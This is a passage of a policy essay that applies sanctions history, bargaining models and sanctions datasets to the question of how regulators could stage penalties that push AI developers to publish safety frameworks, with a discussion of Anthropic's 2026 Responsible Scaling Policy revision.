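The case is also weaker evidence against gradual pressure than Iacoviello suggests. According to Strang, the League left oil out of its sanctions partly because its members feared an Italian attack and the French wanted to keep Italy as an ally. Governments with those concerns would probably not have imposed harsh sanctions in November, whatever they believed about how sanctions work.

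Italy could guess at those fears, though, and the two sides seem to disagree about what a target infers from a small first penalty. Supporters of the enforcement pyramid expect it to conclude that the sender keeps its word, while Iacoviello expects it to conclude that the sender is afraid to do more. Who is right probably depends on why the penalty is small. If the law fixes a modest fine and makes the next one automatic, a developer learns little from the first. But if the regulator could have suspended sales and chose a fine because its own staff use the model, the developer may reasonably decide that the suspension will never come.

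In ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, the historian Nicholas Mulder describes how Germany's defence planners met in December 1935, studied the sanctions on Italy, and set out to make Germany resilient to a blockade. They soon aimed to be independent in fuel within eighteen months, partly by turning coal into petrol. AI developers would watch the first penalty on a rival just as closely. Itskhoki and Ribakova point out that this attention can help whoever imposes the penalty, since one that is severe enough may deter the onlookers and never need repeating.

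### Jakobsen's ideal policy

Jakobsen's work concerns opponents who are already committed, such as a government in the middle of an invasion. He argues that coercive diplomacy will fail against them unless it contains four things, which he calls the "ideal policy":

- **A credible threat to defeat the opponent, or deny it its objective, quickly and at little cost.** A committed opponent probably believes its vital interests are at stake, so the prospect of some pain won't move it.
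- **A deadline.** As noted earlier, it shows resolve and limits stalling.
- **Credible assurances against future demands.** These build trust, without which the opponent has little reason to give way.
- **An offer of rewards for compliance.** Rewards make it less costly to give in.

The threat Jakobsen describes takes away what the opponent wants, while a fine only charges for it. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is an order blocking a model's release until the developer publishes its safety framework. A developer that refuses on principle may pay every fine, but delay is worth far less to it if it can't sell the model in the meantime.

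Haiti is the best case for this view in Jakobsen's tables. Western governments tried sanctions on its military rulers in 1991 and 1992, then more sanctions with a deadline from 1993 to April 1994, and neither worked. Between May and September 1994 they made a credible military threat, again with a deadline, and the rulers stepped down without a shot being fired. But this time they also offered assurances and inducements, including a comfortable exile, so the outcome can't be credited to the threat alone.

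A deadline does little by itself. Many of the failures in the tables had one, including the demand that Iraq leave Kuwait. Iraq is also a difficult case for supporters of a heavy first penalty, because the United Nations embargo of 1990 was about as fast and comprehensive as sanctions get. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* has four authors, three of whom predicted in a newspaper that December that the embargo would work. The war began a month later, before their prediction could be tested.

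Not every success fits the policy either. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 although Western governments had set no deadline and made only implicit threats of force. Jakobsen thinks assurances were crucial there.

### The numerical example with adaptation

In the earlier example, the developer that put the chance of each penalty at 0.9 complied in the second quarter. Now suppose it halves its exposure every quarter, perhaps by moving business elsewhere. A penalty then costs it the full amount in the first quarter, 50% in the second and 25% in the third.

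| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of delay | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Announced penalty | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Expected penalty without adaptation | 4.5 | 13.5 | 36 |
| Remaining exposure | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Expected penalty with adaptation | 4.5 | 6.75 | 9 |

Delay is now worth more than the expected penalty in every quarter, so the developer never complies. If the sender keeps the penalty at 40, the expected penalty drops to 4.5 in the fourth quarter and keeps falling. A penalty of 40 in the first quarter would have meant an expected penalty of 36, and the developer would have complied at once.

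The length of notice matters as much as the size of the penalty. If the developer starts to adapt on the day of the announcement, a penalty of 40 with one quarter's notice becomes an expected penalty of 18, which is still enough. With two quarters' notice, the expected penalty is 9 and the threat fails. This favors a short deadline, but it conflicts with the earlier advice to allow more time when the sender doesn't know how long the work will take. The best compromise is probably to demand something small enough to finish quickly.

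The example favors the heavy first penalty more than it appears to. A steeper schedule would also have worked, since any second-quarter penalty above about 22 would have been more than the adaptation could offset. The example also assumes that adapting is free. Over the three quarters, adapting earns the developer only 4.25 more than complying on the second date would have, so it wouldn't adapt if doing so cost more than that. A developer that expected years of pressure would pay more to adapt.

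### How an AI developer could adapt

Moving the company's legal seat is the most obvious step but often the least useful. It may help against a government whose powers depend on where a company is registered, but not against one that regulates everyone who sells in its territory. Moving the servers is harder. A developer can rent computing power abroad fairly quickly if there is spare capacity, but building a data centre takes much longer.

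A developer could stockpile chips, as Italy stockpiled war supplies, to protect itself against a threat to cut off new ones, but this would work only until rivals with newer chips pulled ahead. It could also sell its models to more government departments, which would make any suspension more harmful to the government imposing it, undermining the first of Iacoviello's conditions.

A developer that withholds its products from a region loses its sales there, but it also leaves the regulator with much less to penalise. Customers who miss the product may well blame the regulator, as Italians blamed the League. The developer could also hold back only its newest model and keep most of its income from the region.

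The most worrying response would be for the developer to release its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so suspending sales later would not recall it, and nobody can make every user keep the safeguards. The developer would give up income and could never reverse the decision, but it might still prefer this to a long ban. A sender should consider that before threatening one.

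Some of these moves will be bluffs. Cilizoglu and Bapat (2020), in *Economic coercion and the problem of sanctions-proofing*, study governments that protect themselves from sanctions by borrowing abroad. The state imposing sanctions can't see whether a friendly state is lending to the target, so a target without such a lender has a reason to pretend to have one. A developer that talks about leaving the country may also be bluffing. Signed leases and transferred staff would be better evidence that it intends to leave.

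Few developers could halve their exposure in three months by relocating or replacing a large market, so a heavy early penalty could take effect before they adapted in these ways. But they might be able to withhold a product or release model weights within days, and a sudden heavy penalty seems more likely to provoke these responses than to prevent them.

### Objections and replies

In many countries, a court can overturn a penalty that is out of proportion to the offence, and publishing a document late doesn't look like a grave offence. A contributor quoted in Fourth Freedom Forum's *Time to Recalibrate US Sanctions for Human Rights* complains of similar disproportion in foreign policy. Targeted sanctions were supposed to let governments choose measures that matched the severity of the violation, but the contributor says powerful Western governments imposed them all together, causing the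 most pain for little political result.

One reply is that the penalty should match the danger of the model, not the lateness of the paperwork. This is persuasive when a developer is about to release an untested model, but much less so when it is three weeks late with a report on an old one. Another is that a suspension that ends as soon as the developer complies is easier to defend than an enormous fine. Whoever imposes the penalty needs to be fairly sure it is lawful, because a developer can adapt during the months a court case takes.

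Even a lawful penalty may be so heavy that the government imposing it cannot keep it in place. In April 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on Rusal, a Russian company that made 7 per cent of the world's aluminium. Fishman recounts that aluminium prices soon jumped 10 per cent and American companies protested. The administration quickly issued licences that cancelled most of the effect, and eventually withdrew the sanctions. A regulator that suspended a widely used AI model could face the same pressure to back down within a week.

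Fishman proposes that officials keep sanctions plans ready, as armed forces keep military plans, with forecasts of the damage to their own side, and discuss them regularly with allies. This would also help with a problem Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge: decisive measures usually need allies, who take time to persuade. A heavy threat can also work on a target that largely disbelieves it, as the thresholds in the original example showed. But if a sender backs down, as the United States did over Rusal, targets will believe its next threat even less.

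A heavy first penalty also treats a firm that misread the demand the same as one that is defying it. The sender can reduce this risk by first making the small two-week request described earlier, and by cancelling the penalty for any firm that delivers within days of it. The sender may still lose the help of the developer's safety staff, and advocates of the heavy first penalty have no very good answer to that.

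The last objection is that a sender that starts with its heaviest penalty has nothing left to threaten. The usual answer is that a penalty that grows every day keeps adding pressure, and the sender can still offer to stop it. Two cases that Mulder describes in the ChinaTalk interview, both involving countries for which oil was vital, suggest how much depends on that offer. In the summer of 1940, Britain and the United States restricted Spain's oil for a few weeks and then lifted the restriction, which Mulder thinks worked very well. In 1941, after a year of lighter restrictions on Japan, the United States froze its foreign assets and cut off its oil, and officials made the measures very hard to undo. Japan's leaders believed they were encircled, and they attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

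## The case that the terms matter more than the penalty

Spain got its oil back within weeks, whereas Japan's leaders saw no way to recover theirs. Supporters of a third view think this difference matters more than the speed or severity of the penalty. On this view, targets hold out mainly because they doubt that complying will end the pressure, or because they would lose too much by complying alone.

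The doubt comes from what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which two parties would both gain from a deal but at least one cannot bind itself to keep its side later. A regulator can promise to drop a fine once a developer publishes its safety framework. But once the developer publishes, the regulator has what it wanted and may find reasons to keep the fine. The developer, in turn, can pledge to follow the framework, but may decide that doing so is too burdensome once the fine is gone. So the developer hesitates to publish and the regulator hesitates to lift the fine, even though both would prefer the exchange.

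### Why strong senders often fail

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes this problem worse. The target believes a powerful state's threat because the state can easily carry it out, but doubts that giving in will bring peace because the state can just as easily make another threat next year. They think this helps explain why the United States so often fails to coerce much weaker countries.

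They tested the idea in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who imagined advising their government in 2025. China was demanding that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers. Some respondents read that China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam to divide another group of islands, and others read that it had later pressed Vietnam for more. Those who read that China had kept the deal were about 13 per cent less willing to resist, and found its threats just as believable. Telling respondents that China had military superiority in the region lowered their trust in its assurances but raised their belief in its threats by about twice as much, so its superiority still helped it overall.

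The respondents were ordinary citizens answering a hypothetical question, and a company's lawyers may reason differently. Still, the result suggests that a regulator can earn a reputation for stopping without weakening its threats.

Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models how the prospect of a second demand changes the response to the first. In the model, a sender demands a share of something the target owns, worth 1 in total. If the target refuses, the two fight and the winner takes everything. The sender wins with probability p, and fighting harms each side by some amount, whoever wins. In a single encounter, the target should concede any share up to p plus the harm it would suffer from fighting.

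Suppose p is 0.5. A tough target, for which fighting costs 0.1, will concede up to 0.6, and a weak one, for which fighting costs 0.3, will concede up to 0.8. The sender doesn't know which it faces. Now suppose the sender may later make another demand, over something worth half as much to both sides today. If the weak target concedes at once, it reveals its weakness and the sender will ask for 0.8 again. If it fights, the sender will think it is tough and ask for only 0.6. The weak target therefore refuses anything above 0.7 in the first round.

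The model also implies that threats from stronger senders fail more often. A strong sender loses less by fighting, so it is readier to risk a large demand. If its own cost of fighting is 0.1, its first demand in this example fails 12.5 per cent of the time. If it grows stronger, so that its own cost halves and the target's rises by half, the failure rate rises to 18 per cent. (Both figures assume that the sender initially considers every level of target toughness equally likely.) Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, adds that strong senders tend to underestimate how much reputation a target loses by giving in, so they offer too little, in side payments or reduced demands, to make up for it.

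Sechser's example is the Soviet Union's demands on Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, several islands and a new border to protect Leningrad. At one point his negotiators pointed to a map and kept asking whether Finland would perhaps give up this island. The Finns realised the Soviets were probing for their limit and refused to cooperate. The Soviet Union invaded that November and eventually took more land than it had first demanded, but it lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers in the war.

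A developer can't fight a regulator for the whole market, so the numbers don't apply to AI, but the incentive to look tough probably does. If a developer publishes its framework within a week of a small fine, every government can see that small fines work on it.

This complicates the earlier advice to start with a modest demand and make stricter ones separately. If the sender plans to demand more next year, the developer may have a reason to resist now, even if the sender will lift this year's penalty as promised. Cebul and colleagues suspect that the fear of further demands is strongest when the next demand would resemble the present one, as a demand for a stricter safety framework would. The sender could ease this fear by announcing when it will next revise its demands and what it will not change until then.

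### When the demands are vague or keep growing

*How not to sanction* (Drezner, 2022) examines two campaigns that did enormous economic damage but won no visible concessions: the United Nations sanctions on Iraq between the two Gulf wars and the American sanctions on Iran from 2018.

Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in return for the removal of sanctions, after the Obama administration signalled that it was no longer trying to bring down the Iranian government. Iran kept to the agreement, but President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018 and reimposed the sanctions. Two weeks later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve demands for Iran, eight of which had nothing to do with the nuclear programme. Iran's oil exports fell from more than 2 million barrels a day to under 300,000 by mid-2020. But from May 2019 Iran began to exceed the agreed nuclear limits, and by 2021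 the estimated time to build a bomb had fallen from a year to a few weeks. According to an analysis that Drezner quotes, Iran's leaders thought that Washington had made the demands impossible on purpose and really wanted to overthrow them, a belief that gives a government little reason to negotiate.

The demands made of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War were fairly concrete, such as returning looted Kuwaiti property and accounting for weapons programmes. But American officials also hoped the sanctions would help remove Saddam Hussein, and a 1998 law made his removal stated US policy. Cebul and colleagues report that a senior minister, Tariq Aziz, complained to weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against attack whether it complied or not. Iraq did abandon its weapons programmes during the 1990s, but it would not do so openly. A guarantee might not have made it more open, because Saddam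 also wanted his neighbours to think he still had the weapons.

In a 1999 book, Drezner recommended threatening the most damaging sanctions as soon as possible, which is much the same advice that supporters of a heavy first penalty give. He still thinks costly sanctions are more likely to win concessions, but he now considers cost far from sufficient. He chose Iraq and Iran because they were extreme failures, so they show how excessive demands can ruin a campaign but are weak evidence of how often that happens.

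Drezner advises senders to decide at the outset whether they want to change the target's behaviour or weaken the target. If they want to change its behaviour, they should state clear and feasible demands before imposing any penalty. A regulator that would like a developer to stop building advanced models will struggle to convince it that publishing a framework would be enough. A sender could also unintentionally create the same doubt by asking first for a framework, then for outside testing, and then for the developer's support on new legislation, all under the same penalty.

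### The numerical example with doubt about relief

In the original example, the developer that put the chance of each penalty at 0.9 complied in the second quarter. The example assumed the developer was sure that complying would spare it the penalty. Suppose instead that it thinks complying would spare it the penalty only one time in four.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
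| Value of delay | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected penalty | 4.5 | 13.5 | 36 |
| Value of relief at a one-in-four chance | 1.1 | 3.4 | 9 |
| Chance of relief needed for compliance | None is enough | 74% | 28% |

Even in the third quarter, relief is worth only 9, less than the 10 the developer gains by delay, so it never complies.

Even a developer that fully trusts the sender to end the penalty may delay complying if it fears further demands. Suppose it sees an even chance that complying will bring a second demand, with a loss of 8, and thinks it can avoid this by holding out. Complying in the second quarter is then worth 13.5 minus an expected loss of 4, or 9.5, so the developer waits for the third.

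A larger penalty can make up for some distrust. If a developer sees a one-in-four chance of relief, an announced penalty of 45 would be just enough to make it comply. But no penalty is large enough if the developer expects it never to end, even if it complies, and a sender that keeps raising the penalty may strengthen that expectation.

Making the relief more believable is usually easier than increasing the penalty. A provisional suspension like the one in the Clean Air Act rule does this, and it lets the regulator reimpose the penalty if a developer complies briefly and then stops. A regulator could go further and let an outside body certify that the developer has published what the demand listed, so that the fine ends automatically that day. Drezner also recommends expiry dates for sanctions, because legislators like adding them but find it politically hard to cancel them.

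A developer can use distrust as an excuse. But if the sender has put its terms in writing and given the decision to an outside judge, a developer that still refuses probably has another reason.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

One such reason is competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as seeing no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

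Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell short. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that contains no such commitment.

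Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for action by others. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) itself argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

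Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic's leaders thought the company's models might well reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching safeguards ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic.

Williams and Freund also mention that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing it could oblige the company to pause. A staged deadline has the same weakness whenever the developer itself reports the event that triggers the penalty.

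Critics replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, one critic said that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times, and another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that the policy had always allowed for changes if other developers did not make similar commitments. The record partly supports both sides. According to Williams and Freund, the original exception covered only an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic broadened it in the second version.

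Oliver Habryka, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking a promise. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later warmed to it, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. They still worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

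Anthropic benefits from an argument that lets it keep building and selling models. But it retained some commitments that apply whatever its rivals do. It will maintain its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. These are surely much less of a burden than a long pause. So even if competition is a fair reason for refusing to pause alone, it is a poor reason for failing to publish a document.

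### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with three promises that depend on other developers. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
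- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in its July 2026 version. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals did less, but now promises weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

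Conditional promises can make a large difference to a developer that is worried only about its rivals. Once those rivals have complied, delay may be worth only 2 to that developer, as in the original example. In the table above, relief in the second quarter is worth 3.4 even to a developer that badly distrusts the sender. Relief is now worth more than delay, so the developer complies on the second date.

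If every developer promises to match the others' safeguards once it has strong evidence of them, they can all keep the promise by doing nothing. The evidence will also often be poor, because developers do much of their work in private. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether the conditions apply.

A sender can fix much of this by organising the exchange. Suppose a regulator asks five developers to deposit signed commitments by a certain date, and brings them into force together once it has four. No developer has to go first, and one refusal cannot block the rest. The regulator penalises any developer that misses the deadline. That developer can hardly blame its rivals, since its commitment would have bound it only if most of them had made the same one. An outside body would still have to check that the signatories kept their promises.

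### Inducements

A sender can also make compliance more attractive. For example, a regulator might offer a presumption of compliance, treating any developer that signs and follows an agreed code as obeying the law unless evidence shows otherwise. The developer would save on lawyers and inspections. It would also know what it has to do to comply, which should ease its fear of further demands while the presumption lasts. The regulator would need the power to withdraw the presumption from a developer that signs the code and ignores it.

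Inducements can reward delay, as opponents say. In the table, a benefit worth slightly more than 1 would persuade the distrustful developer to comply in the third quarter. But it would then have received something for holding out that developers who complied on time did not, and others would notice. Raising the developer's estimate of the chance of relief from 25 to 28 per cent would work just as well without rewarding delay.

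If the sender does offer a benefit, it can offer it to every developer from the first day and withdraw it at the first deadline. For the developer that trusts the sender to end the penalty, complying in the first quarter is worth only 4.5. A benefit worth 6, open only to developers that comply in that quarter, raises this to 10.5, and the developer complies at once. Developers that comply later only have their penalties ended. The sender has to apply this rule even to the largest company in the industry, or the others will wait next time.

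## What the statistics say about threats, steps and review dates

Supporters of each of the three views can point to cases that suit them. Researchers have also collected hundreds of threats and sanctions in datasets, which give a rough idea of how often pressure works between governments. Four questions divide the three views:

- Does the threat or the penalty do the work? If most targets give in to the threat, a sender should concentrate on making its threats clear and believable. If they give in only when the penalty hurts, its size and speed matter more.
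- Do steps help or hurt? Supporters of the enforcement pyramid expect a small early penalty to make the later ones believable. Supporters of a heavy first penalty expect it to give the target time to adapt.
- Do fixed dates help? A deadline should make stalling harder, and a review date should stop the sender from drifting. But a target may also sit tight until a review or expiry date and hope the measure ends.
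- Can pressure reach a disengaged target? All three views assume that somebody on the other side is weighing up the costs and the terms.

The datasets help most with the first question and least with the last.

### How often pressure works

Hufbauer and colleagues judged about a third of their 174 sanctions episodes successful. They gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions had contributed, and multiplied them. They counted an episode as a success if the result was at least 9 out of 16. An episode in which the sender got everything it wanted but the sanctions contributed little scored 8 and counted as a failure.

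They concentrated on sanctions that governments had actually imposed, so they missed most of the targets that gave in to a threat. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, describe a dataset that fills this gap. It is usually called TIES, and it covers 1,412 cases in which one or more governments threatened or imposed sanctions to make another government change its policy. The senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases and went no further than a threat in 567. Nearly half the cases are trade disputes, which are probably closer to a quarrel with a company than a war is. The success rate depends heavily on what counts as success:

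| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, wholly or partly | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gives in, or the two sides settle | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The sender does better than the target, in the coder's judgement | 454 | 32% | 44% |

The second row is generous because it counts settlements as successes, and in a settlement the sender usually makes concessions too. A regulator that demanded a full safety framework and accepted half of one in return for dropping its fine might count as successful by that measure. The third row relies on the judgment of the people who coded the cases, who often disagreed about how well each side had done but mostly agreed about which had done better. The last column leaves out 388 cases that were still running or had no clear outcome, and the column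 before it includes them all as failures.

Threats of force have a similar record. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, counted 210 occasions on which one state demanded that another change something material, such as who held a piece of territory, and threatened force if it refused. The target complied in full 87 times (41 per cent). Threats succeeded 36 per cent of the time when the threatening state spent more on its armed forces than the target, and 60 per cent when it spent less. This fits Sechser's argument that targets resist strong states because they fear further demands, but it may also be that weak states make threats only when they are fairly sure of getting their way.

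In all three datasets, pressure failed more often than it worked, unless settlements count as successes. A regulator drawing up a schedule for AI developers should probably expect to need the second stage.

### The selection effect

Most of what people believe about sanctions comes from watching the ones that governments imposed. This makes sanctions look less effective than they are, because the targets most willing to yield do so when threatened, and governments then mostly penalise the stubborn ones.

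Suppose one regulator threatens 100 late developers with a light fine, and another threatens 100 similar developers with a heavy one. The light fine would get 30 developers to comply, and the heavy fine 60. Half of the 30 comply as soon as they hear the threat, compared with nine in ten of the 60, because developers facing the heavy fine have more to gain by avoiding it.

| | Light fine | Heavy fine |
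|---|---|---|
| Developers that would yield if fined | 30 | 60 |
| Comply at the threat | 15 | 54 |
| Hold out and receive the fine | 85 | 46 |
| Comply after the fine | 15 | 6 |
| Success rate of the fines imposed | 18% | 13% |
| Success rate of the whole policy | 30% | 60% |

Anyone who studied only the imposed fines would conclude that heavy ones work slightly worse than light ones, even though the heavy fine got twice as many developers to comply. This makes the earlier finding that successful sanctions cost their targets about twice as much as failed ones harder to dismiss than it looked. That finding comes mostly from imposed sanctions, where the selection effect tends to hide any advantage of a heavy penalty.

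Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, describe the same problem with sanctions backed by an international institution. If most targets give in when threatened, the institution penalises only the few that hold out, and its sanctions look useless. They therefore analysed threats as well as penalties, using an earlier version of TIES with 888 cases. They tested eighteen factors that other researchers had linked to success in every possible combination, using 262,143 statistical models. High costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution were associated with success at every stage, with almost any combination of other factors in the model. The results for the remaining factors depended on which others were included.

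Morgan and colleagues report that, in the later version of TIES, sanctions by several governments succeeded 51 per cent of the time and those by a single government 31 per cent. Some of this gap may arise because governments find it easier to agree on a joint penalty when the target is plainly in the wrong. Still, these results support heavy penalties and Braithwaite's advice to bring in more partners, and are less encouraging for a single government imposing small fines.

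### Does the threat or the penalty do the work?

Some scholars think sanctions work mainly at the threat stage, if they work at all, according to Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz, in *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?* The most useful figures on this come from Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, who followed 625 threats in TIES through each stage:

1. The target gave in, wholly or partly, to 134 of the 625 threats, or 21 per cent.
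2. Of the 491 threats that failed, the sender carried out 285, or 58 per cent.
3. The target then gave in to 93 of those 285 penalties, or 33 per cent.

On these figures, a penalty is more likely to succeed than a threat. The result reverses if you leave out every threat that the sender carried out. Targets gave in to 39 per cent of the 340 threats that remain. Researchers who compare "threats" with "imposed sanctions" often use this method, which makes threats look more effective by removing many of their failures.

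A sender deciding what to do needs the success rate for the whole sequence of threats and sanctions. Threats alone succeeded against 21 per cent of targets, and carrying some of them out raised the total to 36 per cent, so threats alone produced somewhat more than half of the successes. In the full TIES data, more successes came after sanctions (314) than before (262), but that count includes settlements and sanctions that nobody is known to have threatened first.

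The senders took no further action on 206 of the failed threats. Some had reached a settlement, which Morgan and Kobayashi do not count as giving in. Others stopped mentioning sanctions, which happened often enough that the TIES coders needed a rule to close a case after a year with no further mention of them. A developer therefore has some historical grounds for doubting that a regulator will carry out its second penalty.

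Political scientists have proposed three reasons why threats succeed. The target may fear the penalty, it may learn from the threat that the sender is serious, or it may see that the sender has publicly committed itself and would lose face by backing down. Losing face should matter most to elected leaders.

The TIES data support the first reason. Using news reports from the time, coders rated the cost that each target could expect as minor, major or severe. Among cases that ended at the threat stage, the odds of success were almost six times as high with each step up that scale. A threat with a 10 per cent chance of success at one level would have about a 39 per cent chance at the next. But this comparison also leaves out the threats that senders carried out, so it may exaggerate the effect of a bigger threat.

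Support for the other two reasons is indirect. One test uses close diplomatic ties as a sign that the target can judge how serious the sender is, and measures them by the number of alliances needed to link the two countries. Close ties and a democratic sender did not raise the success rate of threats, but both raised it relative to that of imposed sanctions. Between direct allies, threats did better than imposed sanctions, but this advantage reversed as the chain of alliances grew longer. A regulator that publicly commits to a schedule might gain a similar advantage, but on this evidence the size of the penalty matters more.

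Morgan and Kobayashi also describe a model, developed by Morgan and Anne Miers, of why a sender would keep imposing penalties that usually fail. As in Sechser's bargaining model, the sender can't tell weak targets, which would yield to a penalty, from tough ones, and weak targets sometimes hold out to look tough. If the sender never penalised targets that held out, every weak target would hold out.

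Suppose a successful penalty gives the sender a net gain of 10 and a failed one a net loss of 5. Imposing a penalty is then worthwhile if at least one target in three will yield to it. If more than a third of those holding out were weak, the sender would penalise all of them, and weak targets would no longer gain by holding out. If fewer were, the sender would penalise nobody, and more weak targets would hold out. The weak share of those holding out therefore settles at a third. This matches the real figure of 33 per cent only because of the numbers chosen here. A penalty that fails two times in three can still be part of a sensible policy, because it makes other targets take the threat seriously.

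Morgan and Kobayashi found that governments do not behave as the model predicts. It predicts that threats will succeed more often when the sender cares more about the issue, but threats over security issues, which they assumed senders care about most, succeeded less often. It also predicts that senders will hesitate to impose a penalty that would badly hurt the target, since a target that defies such a threat is probably tough, but senders were more willing to impose such penalties. Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that senders and targets seem to pay very little attention to each other, at least in the ways the theory requires.

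That is a reason for caution about the numerical examples in earlier sections, which assume a very attentive developer. Several of these studies found that targets respond to cost, but it is much less certain that targets study the sender closely enough to notice the difference between a probability of 0.5 and one of 0.9.

### Do steps help or hurt?

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether gradual sanctions work better or worse than sudden ones. Existing datasets tend to record each sanction as a single event, as Grauvogel and Attia point out in their work on how sanctions end. A penalty that a government tightened five times over three years may therefore look the same as one it imposed in full on the first day.

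Even with better records, the comparison would be difficult, because the selection effect also operates from one step to the next. Say a regulator writes to 100 late developers and 50 comply. It fines the other 50, and 20 comply. It suspends the sales of the remaining 30, and 6 comply. The success rates are 50, 40 and 20 per cent. Suspension has the lowest rate because only the most stubborn developers reach that step. If the regulator had started with suspension, it might well have moved all 76 developers that complied at some point.

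The same sorting makes it hard to learn from how long sanctions last. GIGA (2019), a research institute in Hamburg, reports that sanctions are more likely to succeed early on. In TIES, about half of all cases with a known end date ended within a year, and three quarters within 2.7 years. Early successes would be more common under any schedule, because the targets that find it easiest to comply do so first. These figures are therefore little evidence for imposing a heavy penalty at the start, though supporters of that approach cite them.

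A laboratory experiment comes closer to a fair test. In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (Van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024), people played a game in which each player gains by taking more of a shared resource, but everyone loses if it runs out. Players could penalise one another under either graduated or strict rules. Graduated sanctions worked better than strict ones in the long term. The results also partly supported the idea that sanctions work better when players choose the type themselves.

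An advantage of experiments is that researchers decide who faces which rule, so the stubborn players don't all end up under the strict one. This experiment supports Ostrom's account of villages and pastures, but as evidence about AI it has the same limits as her account. The players are equals with small sums at stake. None of them can move to another country or find a new supplier, so the experiment leaves out the adaptation that worries supporters of a heavy first penalty. The benefit also appeared in the long term, and a sender facing a release in six weeks can't wait that long.

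Sechser's data give a hint about first steps. When the state making a threat followed it with a show of force, such as mobilising troops, the target complied in full 50 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent when it did not. This gap exists even though targets that gave in at once left no time for a show of force, which should raise the second figure. Part of the gap must come from threats that were never serious, since a state that is bluffing has less reason to mobilise.

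Imposing a small fine, like mobilising troops, takes some effort and shows that the party making the threat has begun to act. But mobilised troops also make the next step possible, while a regulator that has collected a small fine is no better equipped to suspend a model. This suggests using the first stage to do something the second stage needs. For example, on the day it imposes the fine, the regulator could also apply to a court for permission to suspend sales.

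GIGA found that senders removed sanctions gradually in more than 43 per cent of cases. It recommends tying each reduction to a clear benchmark, arguing that this gives the target a reason to make small changes. Gradual removal would suit a demand that takes a long time to meet, such as building a whole testing programme, better than a demand to publish one document.

### Clear terms

There is less evidence on what a sender should write into a sanctions measure, but some of it bears directly on staged deadlines. *International Sanctions Termination Dataset* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2021) covers 399 cases of sanctions by the European Union, the United Nations, the United States and regional organisations between 1990 and 2018. It uses official documents instead of news reports, and records whether each measure had an expiry date, a review provision and stated termination requirements. If several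 senders penalised the same country, each sender's sanctions count as a separate case.

Attia and Grauvogel (2023), in *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018*, examined how these features affect the length of sanctions. Clear termination requirements were associated with shorter sanctions. Changes in the sender's goals and investment in bodies to monitor the sanctions were both associated with significantly longer ones. Supporters of better terms would expect the result on changing goals.

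Sanctions that end sooner have not necessarily succeeded, though. Of the 292 cases in GIGA's earlier version of the dataset, senders had lifted around 85 per cent by 2018, but fewer than half of all sanctions ended with some degree of compliance. Many of the rest ended because the sender tired of them or a new government took office. For example, in early 2009 President Obama lifted sanctions on 44 countries that had refused to promise Americans immunity from the International Criminal Court.

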